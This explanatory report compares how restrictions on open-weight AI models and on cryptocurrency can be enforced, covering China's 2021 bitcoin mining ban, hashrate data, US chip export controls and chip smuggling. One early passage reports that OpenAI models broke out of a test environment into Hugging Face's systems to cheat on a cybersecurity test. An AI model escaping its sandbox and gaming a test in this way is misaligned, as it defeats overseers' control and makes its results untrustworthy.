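# Which restrictions on open-weight AI models can be enforced: the evidence from cryptocurrency

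## Open-weight models, cryptocurrencies and what enforcement means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A cryptocurrency is digital money whose accounts are kept by a network of computers, with no bank in charge. Governments have been trying to ban, license and police cryptocurrency for about fifteen years, with mixed results. They are now considering restrictions on open-weight models, most visibly in the United States since July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a very large model called Kimi K3. Both technologies are difficult to restrict because the software keeps working even if its developers refuse to help or are no longer around.

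### What weights are, and what publishing them changes

A language model gets its abilities from training, in which a computer gradually adjusts a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma compare a model's source code to the blueprint of a building and its weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the rooms. If anything, the comparison understates the importance of the weights, since a model with the right code and random weights produces gibberish. Running a trained model to get outputs, called inference, requires the weight files, some fairly standard code and hardware with enough memory.

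Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are hosted models. Their weights stay on servers that the companies control, and users send requests through a chat page or an API, an interface through which one program calls another. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capabilities, lists the powers that hosting gives a developer: monitoring usage, limiting the rate of requests, cutting off a customer, updating the safeguards and withdrawing the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers "with respect to that copy". Moonshot, for example, can still close an account on its own website, but it cannot access a machine on which someone else runs K3. Nor can it recall the files, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

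An incident from July 2026 shows the difference in practice. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a public repository of models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes Hugging Face's investigation. Staff first tried hosted frontier models, but safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the providers could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. It did not need Z.ai's approval to do this, and an attacker would not have needed it either.

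A developer can publish a model's weights and still keep some legal claims to them. Nobel and colleagues place models on a spectrum of openness. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on permissive terms, while Meta requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get a special licence for its Llama models, and does not release the training data or training code. This is why "open-weight" is more accurate than "open source" for most such models. A developer can enforce this kind of licence against people it can find and sue, but the licence does not technically restrict what anyone can do with the files.

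### The working parts of a cryptocurrency

Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, began running in 2009. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of its blockchain, a ledger of payments. Payments enter the ledger in batches called blocks, and every block contains a mathematical fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old entry would break all the later links.

Some procedure has to settle who adds the next block, and in Bitcoin that procedure is mining. Miners' machines make guesses at a number that would give the new block a fingerprint below a set threshold. Whoever finds one first adds the block and collects newly created coins plus fees. Finding the number takes a great deal of electricity, while checking it takes an instant, so the other computers can verify the result without trusting the miner. The network's hashrate is the number of guesses it makes per second. A high hashrate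 protects the ledger, because someone who wanted to rewrite it would have to out-guess everyone else. (Other blockchains manage without mining. Ethereum, the best known of them, dropped it in 2022.)

Owning bitcoin means knowing a private key, a secret number that authorises payments from a particular address on the ledger. Owners can keep the key themselves in a private wallet, which may be an app, a small device or a sheet of paper. Many people prefer to leave the key with an exchange, a business that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other cryptocurrency, and have an account balance much as they would at a bank.

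Since the ledger is public, anyone can follow coins from address to address. A mixer makes this harder by pooling many users' coins and paying them out to new addresses. Some mixers are businesses, and others are smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run when called. An author can write a smart contract that nobody, including the author, can later change or remove.

A Bitcoin wallet, an unchangeable smart contract and a copy of GLM 5.2 on a company's own server all run without permission from whoever wrote them. Private use of a model is harder to police than bitcoin payments, because a model needs one machine and leaves no public trace, whereas a blockchain needs a network of other people running compatible software and publishes every payment. But a model can need much more hardware than a wallet, which runs on any phone. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators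 (specialised AI chips) for K3.

### What a restriction can aim at, and what can follow

Much of the public argument in 2026 was about whether the United States could "ban" Chinese open-weight models at all. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reported that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. A source quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described something "slower and more durable" than a ban, in which procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure would get American companies to drop these models anyway. Both accounts may well be right. Uko's point concerns anybody with an internet connection, and the Axios source was talking about companies with reputations and government contracts. The word "ban" runs together at least five activities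 that a government might restrict:

- Training. The rule falls on the developer and on whoever supplies the chips. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 works this way: according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it imposes licensing requirements meant to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced US chips in overseas data centres.
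- Release, meaning the developer's decision to publish the weights.
- Copying, which takes in downloading the files, passing them on and simply keeping them.
- Hosting, or running the model as a service for other people. The White House once considered an order under which US companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach, Axios reported.
- Use, by a company, a private person or the government itself. Officials in 2026 discussed which models federal agencies should be allowed to run.

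The number of people who have to obey rises steeply down this list, at least as far as copying. Only a few companies train models of K3's size, but nobody can count the people who hold a copy of a popular model.

If a restriction has some effect, the activity may stop or shrink. It may also move to another country (displacement), or users may switch to an unrestricted product that does the same job (substitution). A company that replaces K3 with a similar model from a firm that isn't blacklisted has obeyed the law but changed very little. Finally, law-abiding users may leave while people who ignore the law take over the activity.

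Headline figures can hide that last outcome. If a banned model had 1,000 organisations as users, ten of them criminal groups, and only the other 990 complied, total use would fall by 99 per cent but criminal use would not fall at all. Security could get worse if firms in Hugging Face's position were among the 990. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is supposed to protect.

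Whether a restriction has succeeded depends on its aim. US officials in 2026 complained about both cybersecurity risks and stolen technology, while critics such as David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, suspected the leading American labs of wanting the government to remove their competition. Getting 990 out of 1,000 users to leave would be enough to deny Moonshot its American customers, but it would do nothing to keep a hacking tool from hackers.

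### Whom a government can order

A restriction can be enforced only if someone who receives an order could actually stop the activity. There must also be few enough such parties to supervise, since an agency can supervise fifty firms but not fifty million people. They must be within the state's jurisdiction, which in practice means that they have staff, property or customers it can reach. The authorities must be able to detect breaches, and users must not be able to easily move elsewhere or find a substitute.

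A chokepoint is a stage that most users must pass through, controlled by a few identifiable parties that the law can reach. Chokepoints make rules easier to enforce. Almost every worker owes income tax, for example, but many governments collect most of it from employers, who are far fewer and keep records.

A government might want to stop a particular person from moving her bitcoin. She may have left the coins with an exchange or hold the key in a private wallet.

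| Question | Coins at an exchange | Coins in a private wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a party to order? | Yes. The exchange holds the key and can freeze the account. | Only the owner. The wallet's author does not have the key. |
| Are such parties few? | Fairly few. Large exchanges handle much of the trade. | No. Every owner is a separate case. |
| Are they within jurisdiction? | Often. An exchange needs bank accounts and, in many countries, a licence. | Only if the owner is. |
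| Can the authorities see breaches? | Yes, if the exchange keeps records of who its customers are. | In part. The ledger shows the payment and leaves out the payer's name. |
| Can users move or find a substitute? | Yes, to a foreign exchange or a private wallet. | Yes. The owner can carry the key abroad or copy it in seconds. |

The exchange does well on every row of the table except the last, but that weakness can cancel its other advantages. A customer who expects a freeze can withdraw her coins to a private wallet, after which the order binds only her. A court may still threaten her with prison, and such threats do work, but the government has to find her first and then do the same for the next owner.

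The right-hand column does not apply to every cryptocurrency. A stablecoin is a token that an issuer promises to redeem for ordinary money, usually a dollar each. The issuers of the two largest, USDC and USDT, keep special control over their tokens on the blockchain, which lets them freeze tokens even in a private wallet. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) puts these two at over 80 per cent of the stablecoin market by value, with about $147 billion of them on Ethereum alone in February 2026. Bitcoin has no issuer that could be ordered to freeze it, although it can look the same as a stablecoin to the person holding it.

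### Kimi K3 in July 2026

American interest in restricting Chinese models began before K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which would have required a licence to export US-controlled technology to them. Officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation blocked that proposal and several like it, according to Axios. On 14 July 2026 an unnamed senior official still left room for further executive action, as Semafor reported in *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026).

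Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July. In *Kimi K3* (2026), the company gave the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and promised to release the full weights by 27 July. At first K3 was only a hosted model, which customers could use through Moonshot's website and API. Outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Scientific American reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that within days Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions.

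The following week, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, in this case Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". The administration was still careful to defend open-weight models in general, as Axios observed in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open weights as such, and that the discussion was about Chinese models, most of which are open-weight. By 24 July Uren thought that new Entity List designations seemed certain.

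Moonshot published the weights on Monday 27 July, as promised. Willison (2026) put the files at 1.56 terabytes, which is roughly four and a half bits per parameter and small enough for a single consumer hard drive. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that developers anywhere, including in the United States, could now use, copy, modify and redistribute the model. However, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence sets extra conditions for large commercial hosts.

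Meanwhile, the administration backed away from restrictions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, describes weeks of debate over sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected, and officials turned to making American models more competitive. Uren's near-certain prediction had not come true by mid-October, when Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had put no Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation.

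In the eleven days between K3's announcement and its release, Moonshot could have kept the weights from everyone. Moonshot is in China, so the Chinese government was best placed to order it to do so, and according to Uren, that government was reportedly considering export controls on open-weight models. After the release on 27 July, an order to Moonshot could affect only its own service and its future models. The US government could then restrict only the American companies that host or use K3.

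None of this shows that a ban would have failed, because, according to the Decoder, lobbying stopped the American plans before anyone tried to enforce one. In November, Meyers and two co-authors (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented. Several governments did go ahead with bans on cryptocurrency, and China went as far as ordering miners to switch off their machines.

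## China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining and where the miners went

Commercial mining should be the easiest part of Bitcoin for a government to stop, because a mine is a warehouse full of loud, hot machines that use a lot of electricity, while a private key fits on a sheet of paper. In 2020, China did around two-thirds of the world's bitcoin mining, using about 86 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what Finland uses in a year, according to Mellor (2021), *Is China’s Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining’s emissions—or shifting them somewhere else?*

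### The orders of May and June 2021

On 21 May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, met to discuss financial stability. The official summary, *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021), includes a call to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin" in a list of financial risks, with no penalty or deadline. The call was still a serious signal, because the State Council had never targeted mining before, according to the South China Morning Post's *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies*. Provincial governments had to work out how to respond.

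Four days later Inner Mongolia, a coal-burning region that was already trying to cut its energy use, proposed eight measures. The Block's *China's Inner Mongolia set to impose eight measures on crypto mining ban* translates them, and few dealt with miners directly. Industrial parks, data centres and power stations that supported mines would be held responsible under energy law. Telecoms companies involved in mining would lose their licences, and officials who protected miners would face party discipline. Miners would go on a list of dishonest persons, which can bar people from trains and banks.

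Other provinces imposed narrower restrictions. Xinjiang told miners in one industrial hub to shut down. Yunnan ordered action against mines that bought cheap power directly from power stations, avoiding the grid's fees. A notice banning all mining in Yunnan was fake, as Barrett (2021) explained in *Another Chinese province bans Bitcoin mining*.

Sichuan's order came on 18 June, and CoinDesk's *Sichuan becomes latest Chinese province to order bitcoin miner shutdown* has the full text. The State Grid, the national electricity company, had identified 26 companies as likely mines, and local governments had two days to close them. Electricity suppliers also had to check their other customers, immediately cut off any miners they found and report back by 25 June.

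Electricity supply was a very good chokepoint for large mines. The authorities hardly had to search for them, because operators cannot hide a large mine from the company that sells them electricity. In China the state owns most of those companies, and they can stop a mine by cutting off its power.

National rules followed on 24 September, when the main planning agency and ten other authorities prohibited new mining projects and told power generators not to supply miners. They also made the ban on new projects part of how local officials were assessed on saving energy, as Xinhua reported in *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). In 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization had the city's data centres sign pledges not to mine, with higher electricity prices as the penalty.

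### The Cambridge figures

Most of what anyone knows about where mining went in 2021 comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the university's business school. These are its estimates of each country's share of world hashrate:

| Month | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
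| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

Rauchs (2021) stressed in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share of bitcoin mining had fallen a long way before the ban. The ban therefore cannot explain all of the shift.

The American jump between April and August also needs some care. If China's 46 per cent had simply vanished, the American 16.8 per cent would have become 31 per cent of what was left, without anybody in the United States plugging in another machine. But Americans did plug in more. US hashrate rose from 26 exahashes per second in June to 43 in August and 71 in January, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). (An exahash is a billion billion guesses.)

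Only some of those machines had come from China. In Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining* (2021), an executive at the mining company BIT Mining thought Chinese miners were restarting their machines abroad, but she also said overseas buyers were receiving new machines ordered before the crackdown. The chief executive of Marathon, a large American miner, told The Information in June 2021 that his company would add 100,000 machines within a year. Some of this growth would surely have happened without a ban.

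### Where the location data come from

A lone miner might wait years to find a block, so most miners join a mining pool, which combines their guesses and shares out the rewards. When miners connect to the pool's servers, the pool can see their IP addresses, which usually reveal the country they are in. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, a few pools add up their hashrate by country and send the totals to the centre, which scales them up to the whole network. The pools in the sample had between 32 and 38 per cent of world hashrate, and most had once been headquartered in China.

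A miner can get around this method by using a proxy server or a virtual private network (VPN), so that the pool records an address in another country. In August 2021 Ireland and Germany together had 9.2 per cent of recorded world hashrate, although the centre knew of no meaningful mining in either.

The zero recorded for China in July and August may have been wrong. It seemed plausible at first because world hashrate had fallen by 38 per cent in June, which Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, took as a sign that Chinese miners had all stopped at once. But by September, China's recorded share was back up to 22.3 per cent. Miners could not have found or built hidden sites on that scale in a month, so the centre concluded that many had probably kept going all summer behind foreign proxies.

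It also suggested that the miners reappeared on the map because they had switched from distant proxies to ones inside China once their initial alarm had passed. A distant proxy slows the connection, and a miner whose block reaches the network late may earn nothing for it.

China's true share of hashrate after the shutdowns can be roughly estimated from the size of the June fall. If China still had 46 per cent when the shutdowns began, and every machine that stopped was Chinese, then 38 points stopped and 8 kept running, which is about 13 per cent of the smaller network. Neither assumption is quite right, but a figure near 13 per cent is more plausible than zero. It would also mean that the apparent recovery in September was partly miners restarting and partly miners changing their proxies.

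The world total of mining computing power is much more certain than each country's share, because anyone can estimate it from the speed at which new blocks appear. The centre dates the low point to 27 June 2021, at 57 exahashes per second. The total had almost fully recovered by 21 December, at 194, and reached a record 248 in February 2022. China had been the largest mining country, and its ban reduced the world total for about six months.

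### Why mining moves

Miners need electricity, an internet connection and somewhere to put the machines. Unlike a company selling access to an AI model, they have no customers to keep, since a block found in Texas pays the same as one found in Sichuan. Many Chinese miners already moved their machines each year, to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season and back to Xinjiang for the dry months. Rauchs found that Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9 to 61.1 per cent during the 2020 rainy season.

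Bitcoin's own rules then reward whoever is still mining. The software aims for one block every ten minutes on average. To stay near that rate it adjusts the difficulty, which is the average number of guesses needed to find a block. The adjustment happens every 2,016 blocks, which should take 20,160 minutes, or two weeks:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (20,160 minutes ÷ minutes the last 2,016 blocks actually took)

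Suppose that a million identical machines are mining and half of them shut down just after a reset. The remaining half make half as many guesses, so blocks take 20 minutes each and the next 2,016 blocks take four weeks. The formula then multiplies the difficulty by one half, and blocks speed up to ten minutes again. In 2021 the network paid out about 900 new bitcoin a day at the normal rate, so leaving aside fees, the earnings look like this:

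| | Machines | Minutes per block | New bitcoin per day | Bitcoin per machine per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000,000 | 10 | 900 | 0.0009 |
| Half have left, no reset yet | 500,000 | 20 | 450 | 0.0009 |
| After the reset | 500,000 | 10 | 900 | 0.0018 |

The miners still operating earn no more at first, because they get a larger share of a smaller total payout. After the difficulty reset, they earn twice as much per machine for the same electricity.

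On 3 July 2021, Bitcoin's mining difficulty fell by just under 28 per cent, the largest cut in its history. Blocks in the preceding period had therefore averaged almost 14 minutes, and a machine that stayed on through the reset earned about 39 per cent more bitcoin afterwards. Two smaller cuts since late May had already adjusted for some of the miners' departures. Marathon's chief executive had expected to benefit, telling The Information, "I hate to say it, but it's good for us."

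The extra income attracts new machines until another one would barely cover its costs. World hashrate therefore depends mostly on the price of bitcoin and the cost of machines and power. A ban in one country can still lower the total somewhat if miners lose access to very cheap electricity, but those who can find power at a similar price elsewhere will use that instead.

The network has no such automatic way to recover from a fall in the price of bitcoin. Bitcoin lost about half its value between October 2025 and mid-2026, and some mining companies began converting their sites to AI. ChinaTechNews reported in *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) that by late July 2026 difficulty was 19.9 per cent below its peak of the previous November. The 2021 slump was deeper, but the network had regained much of its loss within a few months, whereas it was still shrinking eight months after the 2025 peak.

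### Kazakhstan's turn

Kazakhstan was close to China and had cheap power. For a few months its recorded hashrate was the second-largest of any country, peaking at 27 exahashes per second in October 2021. Electricity then ran short, and repeated power cuts late in the year forced miners to stop temporarily. A week-long internet shutdown during the unrest of January 2022 also halted mining. The government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners.

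It kept up the pressure with electricity rationing and a requirement to sell coins through the country's financial centre in Astana. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts Kazakhstan at about 15 exahashes per second in mid-2026. That is 1.6 per cent of a world total that has grown fivefold since January 2022. (The government has since changed course again, with a decree that offers miners tax exemptions.)

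Kazakhstan, which taxed and rationed mining, now has a far smaller share than China, which banned it. The most likely reason is the local supply of power. When electricity is short, mines compete with homes and factories for it, so officials have a strong reason to find them. Parts of Xinjiang have surplus power. A miner there told Reuters, in a story carried by GulfBase (2025), that much of the region's energy "cannot be transmitted out of Xinjiang" and so people use it for mining. A local official who shuts such a mine removes a paying customer for power that might otherwise go to waste.

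Venezuela's government reaffirmed a total ban on mining in May 2026, yet Philpot's estimate of the country's hashrate rose from 5 to 6 exahashes per second that quarter. The state itself apparently does most of the mining, with power that the grid cannot otherwise use, while the police go after private miners.

### Mining in China since the ban

Some Chinese miners survived the ban by staying small. Forkast's *Beijing banned crypto mining, so China miners went underground* describes one, who called himself Lee and said he had spread about 20 machines over five rural sites and connected them through VPNs. He and his partners had sent their company's machines to the United States and Canada, but he kept his own in China. The authorities were looking for unusual electricity use and IP addresses linked to mining pools, and a house with four machines does not stand out much on either measure.

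Miners like Lee can hardly account for all the mining that continued in China, though. China's 21 per cent share in January 2022 comes to about 40 exahashes per second, which would take some 400,000 machines of the kind Marathon was buying, or 100,000 houses with four machines each. Much of this hashrate must have come from bigger sites, which need a supplier or an official willing to ignore them. Lee himself expected that miners with good connections would be able to stay. In November 2021 the Communist Party expelled Xiao Yi, a former provincial official in Jiangxi accused of abusing his power to support mining, and in March 2022 the anti-corruption authorities warned that some public servants were using state resources to mine.

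The Cambridge map stops in January 2022. The most regular estimates since then come from Hashrate Index, a site run by the mining company Luxor, which combines pool data with machine sales and the use of its firmware, according to *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026*. Hashrate Index had China at 14.1 per cent in late 2025, about 145 exahashes per second, and Philpot has it at 12.2 per cent in mid-2026, about 115. Both times China ranked third, behind the United States and Russia. These figures are not directly comparable with Cambridge's, so the drop from 21 per cent may be partly due to the change of method.

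Other evidence suggests that the revival was real. CryptoQuant, an analytics company, told Reuters in November 2025 that 15 to 20 per cent of the world's mining capacity was in China. Canaan, a large maker of mining machines, got 2.8 per cent of its revenue from China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024. China still allows companies to make and sell the machines, so miners do not have to smuggle them in.

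China has continued to enforce the ban, but the effects are easy to exaggerate. In December 2025 a former Canaan executive wrote on social media that inspections in Xinjiang had taken at least 400,000 machines and roughly 100 exahashes per second offline. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) compared this claim with mining pools' own figures. The steepest losses were at pools serving North America, where a cold snap had led miners to power down, and most of the lost hashrate returned within days. The only lasting drop that appeared to come from China was about 20 exahashes per second.

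Philpot attributes China's decline since then to continued enforcement in Xinjiang. Enforcement probably contributed, but the low bitcoin price hurt miners everywhere. From late 2025 to mid-2026, Hashrate Index's estimates fell by about a fifth for China and 11 per cent for the United States, so enforcement might explain half of China's decline.

### Judging the ban by its aims

Chinese authorities gave several reasons for the ban, and reporters found others. The committee that started it was worried about financial risk, while Inner Mongolia and the September notice emphasised energy. *What helped spur China's crypto crackdown* (2021), a Bloomberg report in Fortune, traced part of the motive to illegal and dangerous coal mining that fed the demand for power. *China cracks down on cryptocurrency mining*, in Arab News, noted that Sichuan's bitcoin mines had to close too, even though they ran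 mostly on hydropower, which suggested wider aims.

If the aim was to use less electricity in China, the ban worked fairly well. If China had kept its April 2021 share of the world's mining, it would have had about 430 exahashes per second in mid-2026, but it had 115. Assuming the machines use 20 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, which is typical of recent equipment, mining at that rate takes 20 to 30 terawatt-hours a year, compared with 86 in 2020. Better machines account for some of the saving, and China's share was already falling before the ban, but these are unlikely to explain a drop this large.

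The ban failed within six months as a way to reduce mining worldwide. It may also have increased pollution, because miners lost Sichuan's hydropower and many moved to Kazakhstan, which gets most of its electricity from coal. A 2022 study in *Joule* by de Vries and three colleagues, cited by the Cambridge centre, suggested that Bitcoin's environmental footprint grew after the ban.

Hashrate is much weaker evidence of whether the ban helped to keep money in the country. The central bank complained in June 2021 that people were using cryptocurrencies for illegal cross-border transfers, according to Baker McKenzie's *China's actions are dragging down bitcoin prices* (2021). A miner can move money abroad by paying for electricity in yuan and selling the coins overseas for dollars, and closing mines makes that harder. But somebody in Shanghai can move savings overseas just as well with coins mined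 in Texas. To stop that, the government had to act against the exchanges and payment firms that people use to turn yuan into bitcoin.

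## AI chips: who can train and who can run a large model

China's ban pushed bitcoin miners abroad because a mining machine earns the same anywhere with cheap power. The United States has also tried to control hardware, restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Controlling AI chips is a better way to stop someone from training a very large model than controlling mining machines is to stop mining, but it is a poor way to stop people from running a model whose weights are already public.

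### How AI chips compare with mining machines

Very few companies make bitcoin mining machines or leading AI chips. Three Chinese companies, Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan, make nearly all the world's mining machines. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* treats this concentration as a weakness of hardware control, because control depends on the cooperation of a handful of private firms. But the United States can control AI chips only because so few firms produce them.

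The two differ more in how a buyer has to use the hardware. A mining machine makes its guesses without waiting for other machines. When chips train a large model, each one calculates corrections to the weights from its own share of the data, and the chips then combine their corrections before taking the next step. For a model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, a full set of corrections takes up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. A gigabit home connection would need more than twelve hours to send that once, and training takes many thousands of steps. Developers therefore put the chips in one place and join them with very fast links. Some researchers are working on training across distant sites that exchange data less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) counts this among the main threats to any policy that relies on controlling chips.

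A useful training installation is also expensive. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice:

10²⁵ operations ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 790 years on one chip

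Finishing the training run in 90 days would take about 3,200 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost close to $100 million, not counting the building, the network and the power. By contrast, a cryptocurrency miner can start with one machine for a few thousand dollars.

However, AI training is no easier to detect than mining. Those 3,200 chips would draw about 4 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,200 mining machines. An electricity company would notice, but Ansari points out that it could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone. Bitcoin mines were easier for power companies in Sichuan to identify because few other businesses look like them.

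The reward for evading the rules also differs between Bitcoin and AI. When Chinese miners switched off, Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment raised the earnings of everyone still mining. In AI, one laboratory's loss of chips does not make anyone else's chips train models faster. But scarcity raises the price Chinese buyers will pay, which gives smugglers a reason to take risks. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad over the internet.

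### US chip controls since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the original rules. They required a licence to send China any chip above certain performance thresholds, and also covered machines for making such chips. A year later BIS tightened the rules to close loopholes, as *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes. From 17 November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to supply the chips to a company headquartered in China, even if they were going to a subsidiary in another country. BIS was still explaining this requirement two and a half years later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

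The policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system and capped the computing power that many countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The administration had also stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to stay under the earlier thresholds, but in August it allowed sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

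In January 2026 the administration relaxed the controls further. Officials had until then refused by default any application to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that policy with case-by-case review. Total shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to check the chips being exported. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, remained off limits.

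The November 2026 rule, by contrast, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thinks that chips sold there may end up in China. The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The November rule's main purpose, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting access to chips.

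These reversals make the controls hard to judge, because Chinese developers have never faced the same rules for long and have always been able to buy some American chips legally. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in early December 2026 Nvidia was no longer selling H200s under licence, but had earned $2.4 billion from weaker chips in China in the previous quarter.

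### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips smuggled into China. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that hundreds of thousands have reached the country, but does not explain how the firm produced it. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether smuggling is a minor or a major source of supply.

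Court cases give firmer numbers, but they cover only the smuggling that investigators have caught. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or under 4 per cent of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for a year. A single developer with all of them could still have done a training run of 10²⁵ operations in less than two months.

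The prices that Chinese buyers pay are better evidence that the controls have some effect. Stan describes financing documents, seen by Bloomberg, for a deal in which Moonshot would rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The rent was $64.8 million, about four and a half times the American rate by Bloomberg's estimate. If the documents are genuine, Moonshot agreed to a price that no company would pay if the chips were easy to get.

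### The allegation against Moonshot

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's Fable and of using banned chips. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) quotes his post, which said Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand". The GB300 is another Blackwell product. Kratsios said only that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips to train its models, so even by his account the link to K3 was partly an inference.

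Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia answered requests for comment at the time. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the administration about the remedy, arguing that the United States should embrace Chinese AI, not ban it (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If the allegation is true, Moonshot also broke Chinese rules, because China has its own restrictions on importing Nvidia chips (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

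The Qingyang documents became public in November. Moonshot said they were inaccurate and that it had no business relationship with the owner of the servers, a Beijing company that describes itself on its website as a drone distributor. Nvidia said the firms involved were not its customers and received no support from it. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained an export licence. Even if the documents are accurate, they do not support the July allegation, because they date the deal to August and Moonshot had published K3's weights in July.

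Huang later acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reported.

### Finding chips after they are sold

An exporter can check a buyer before the sale, but has little way of knowing where the chips are a year later. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check where chips are. The options include inspections, statements by the companies that own the chips, and a "ping", in which a chip answers a signal from a computer at a known location.

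A ping works because no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a computer in Bangkok signals a chip and gets a reply in six milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal had to travel there and back. China is about 800 kilometres from Bangkok at the nearest point, so the chip cannot be there. Network delays can make a chip look further away than it is, but never closer. The reply must carry a signature that only that chip can produce, because otherwise another machine could answer for it.

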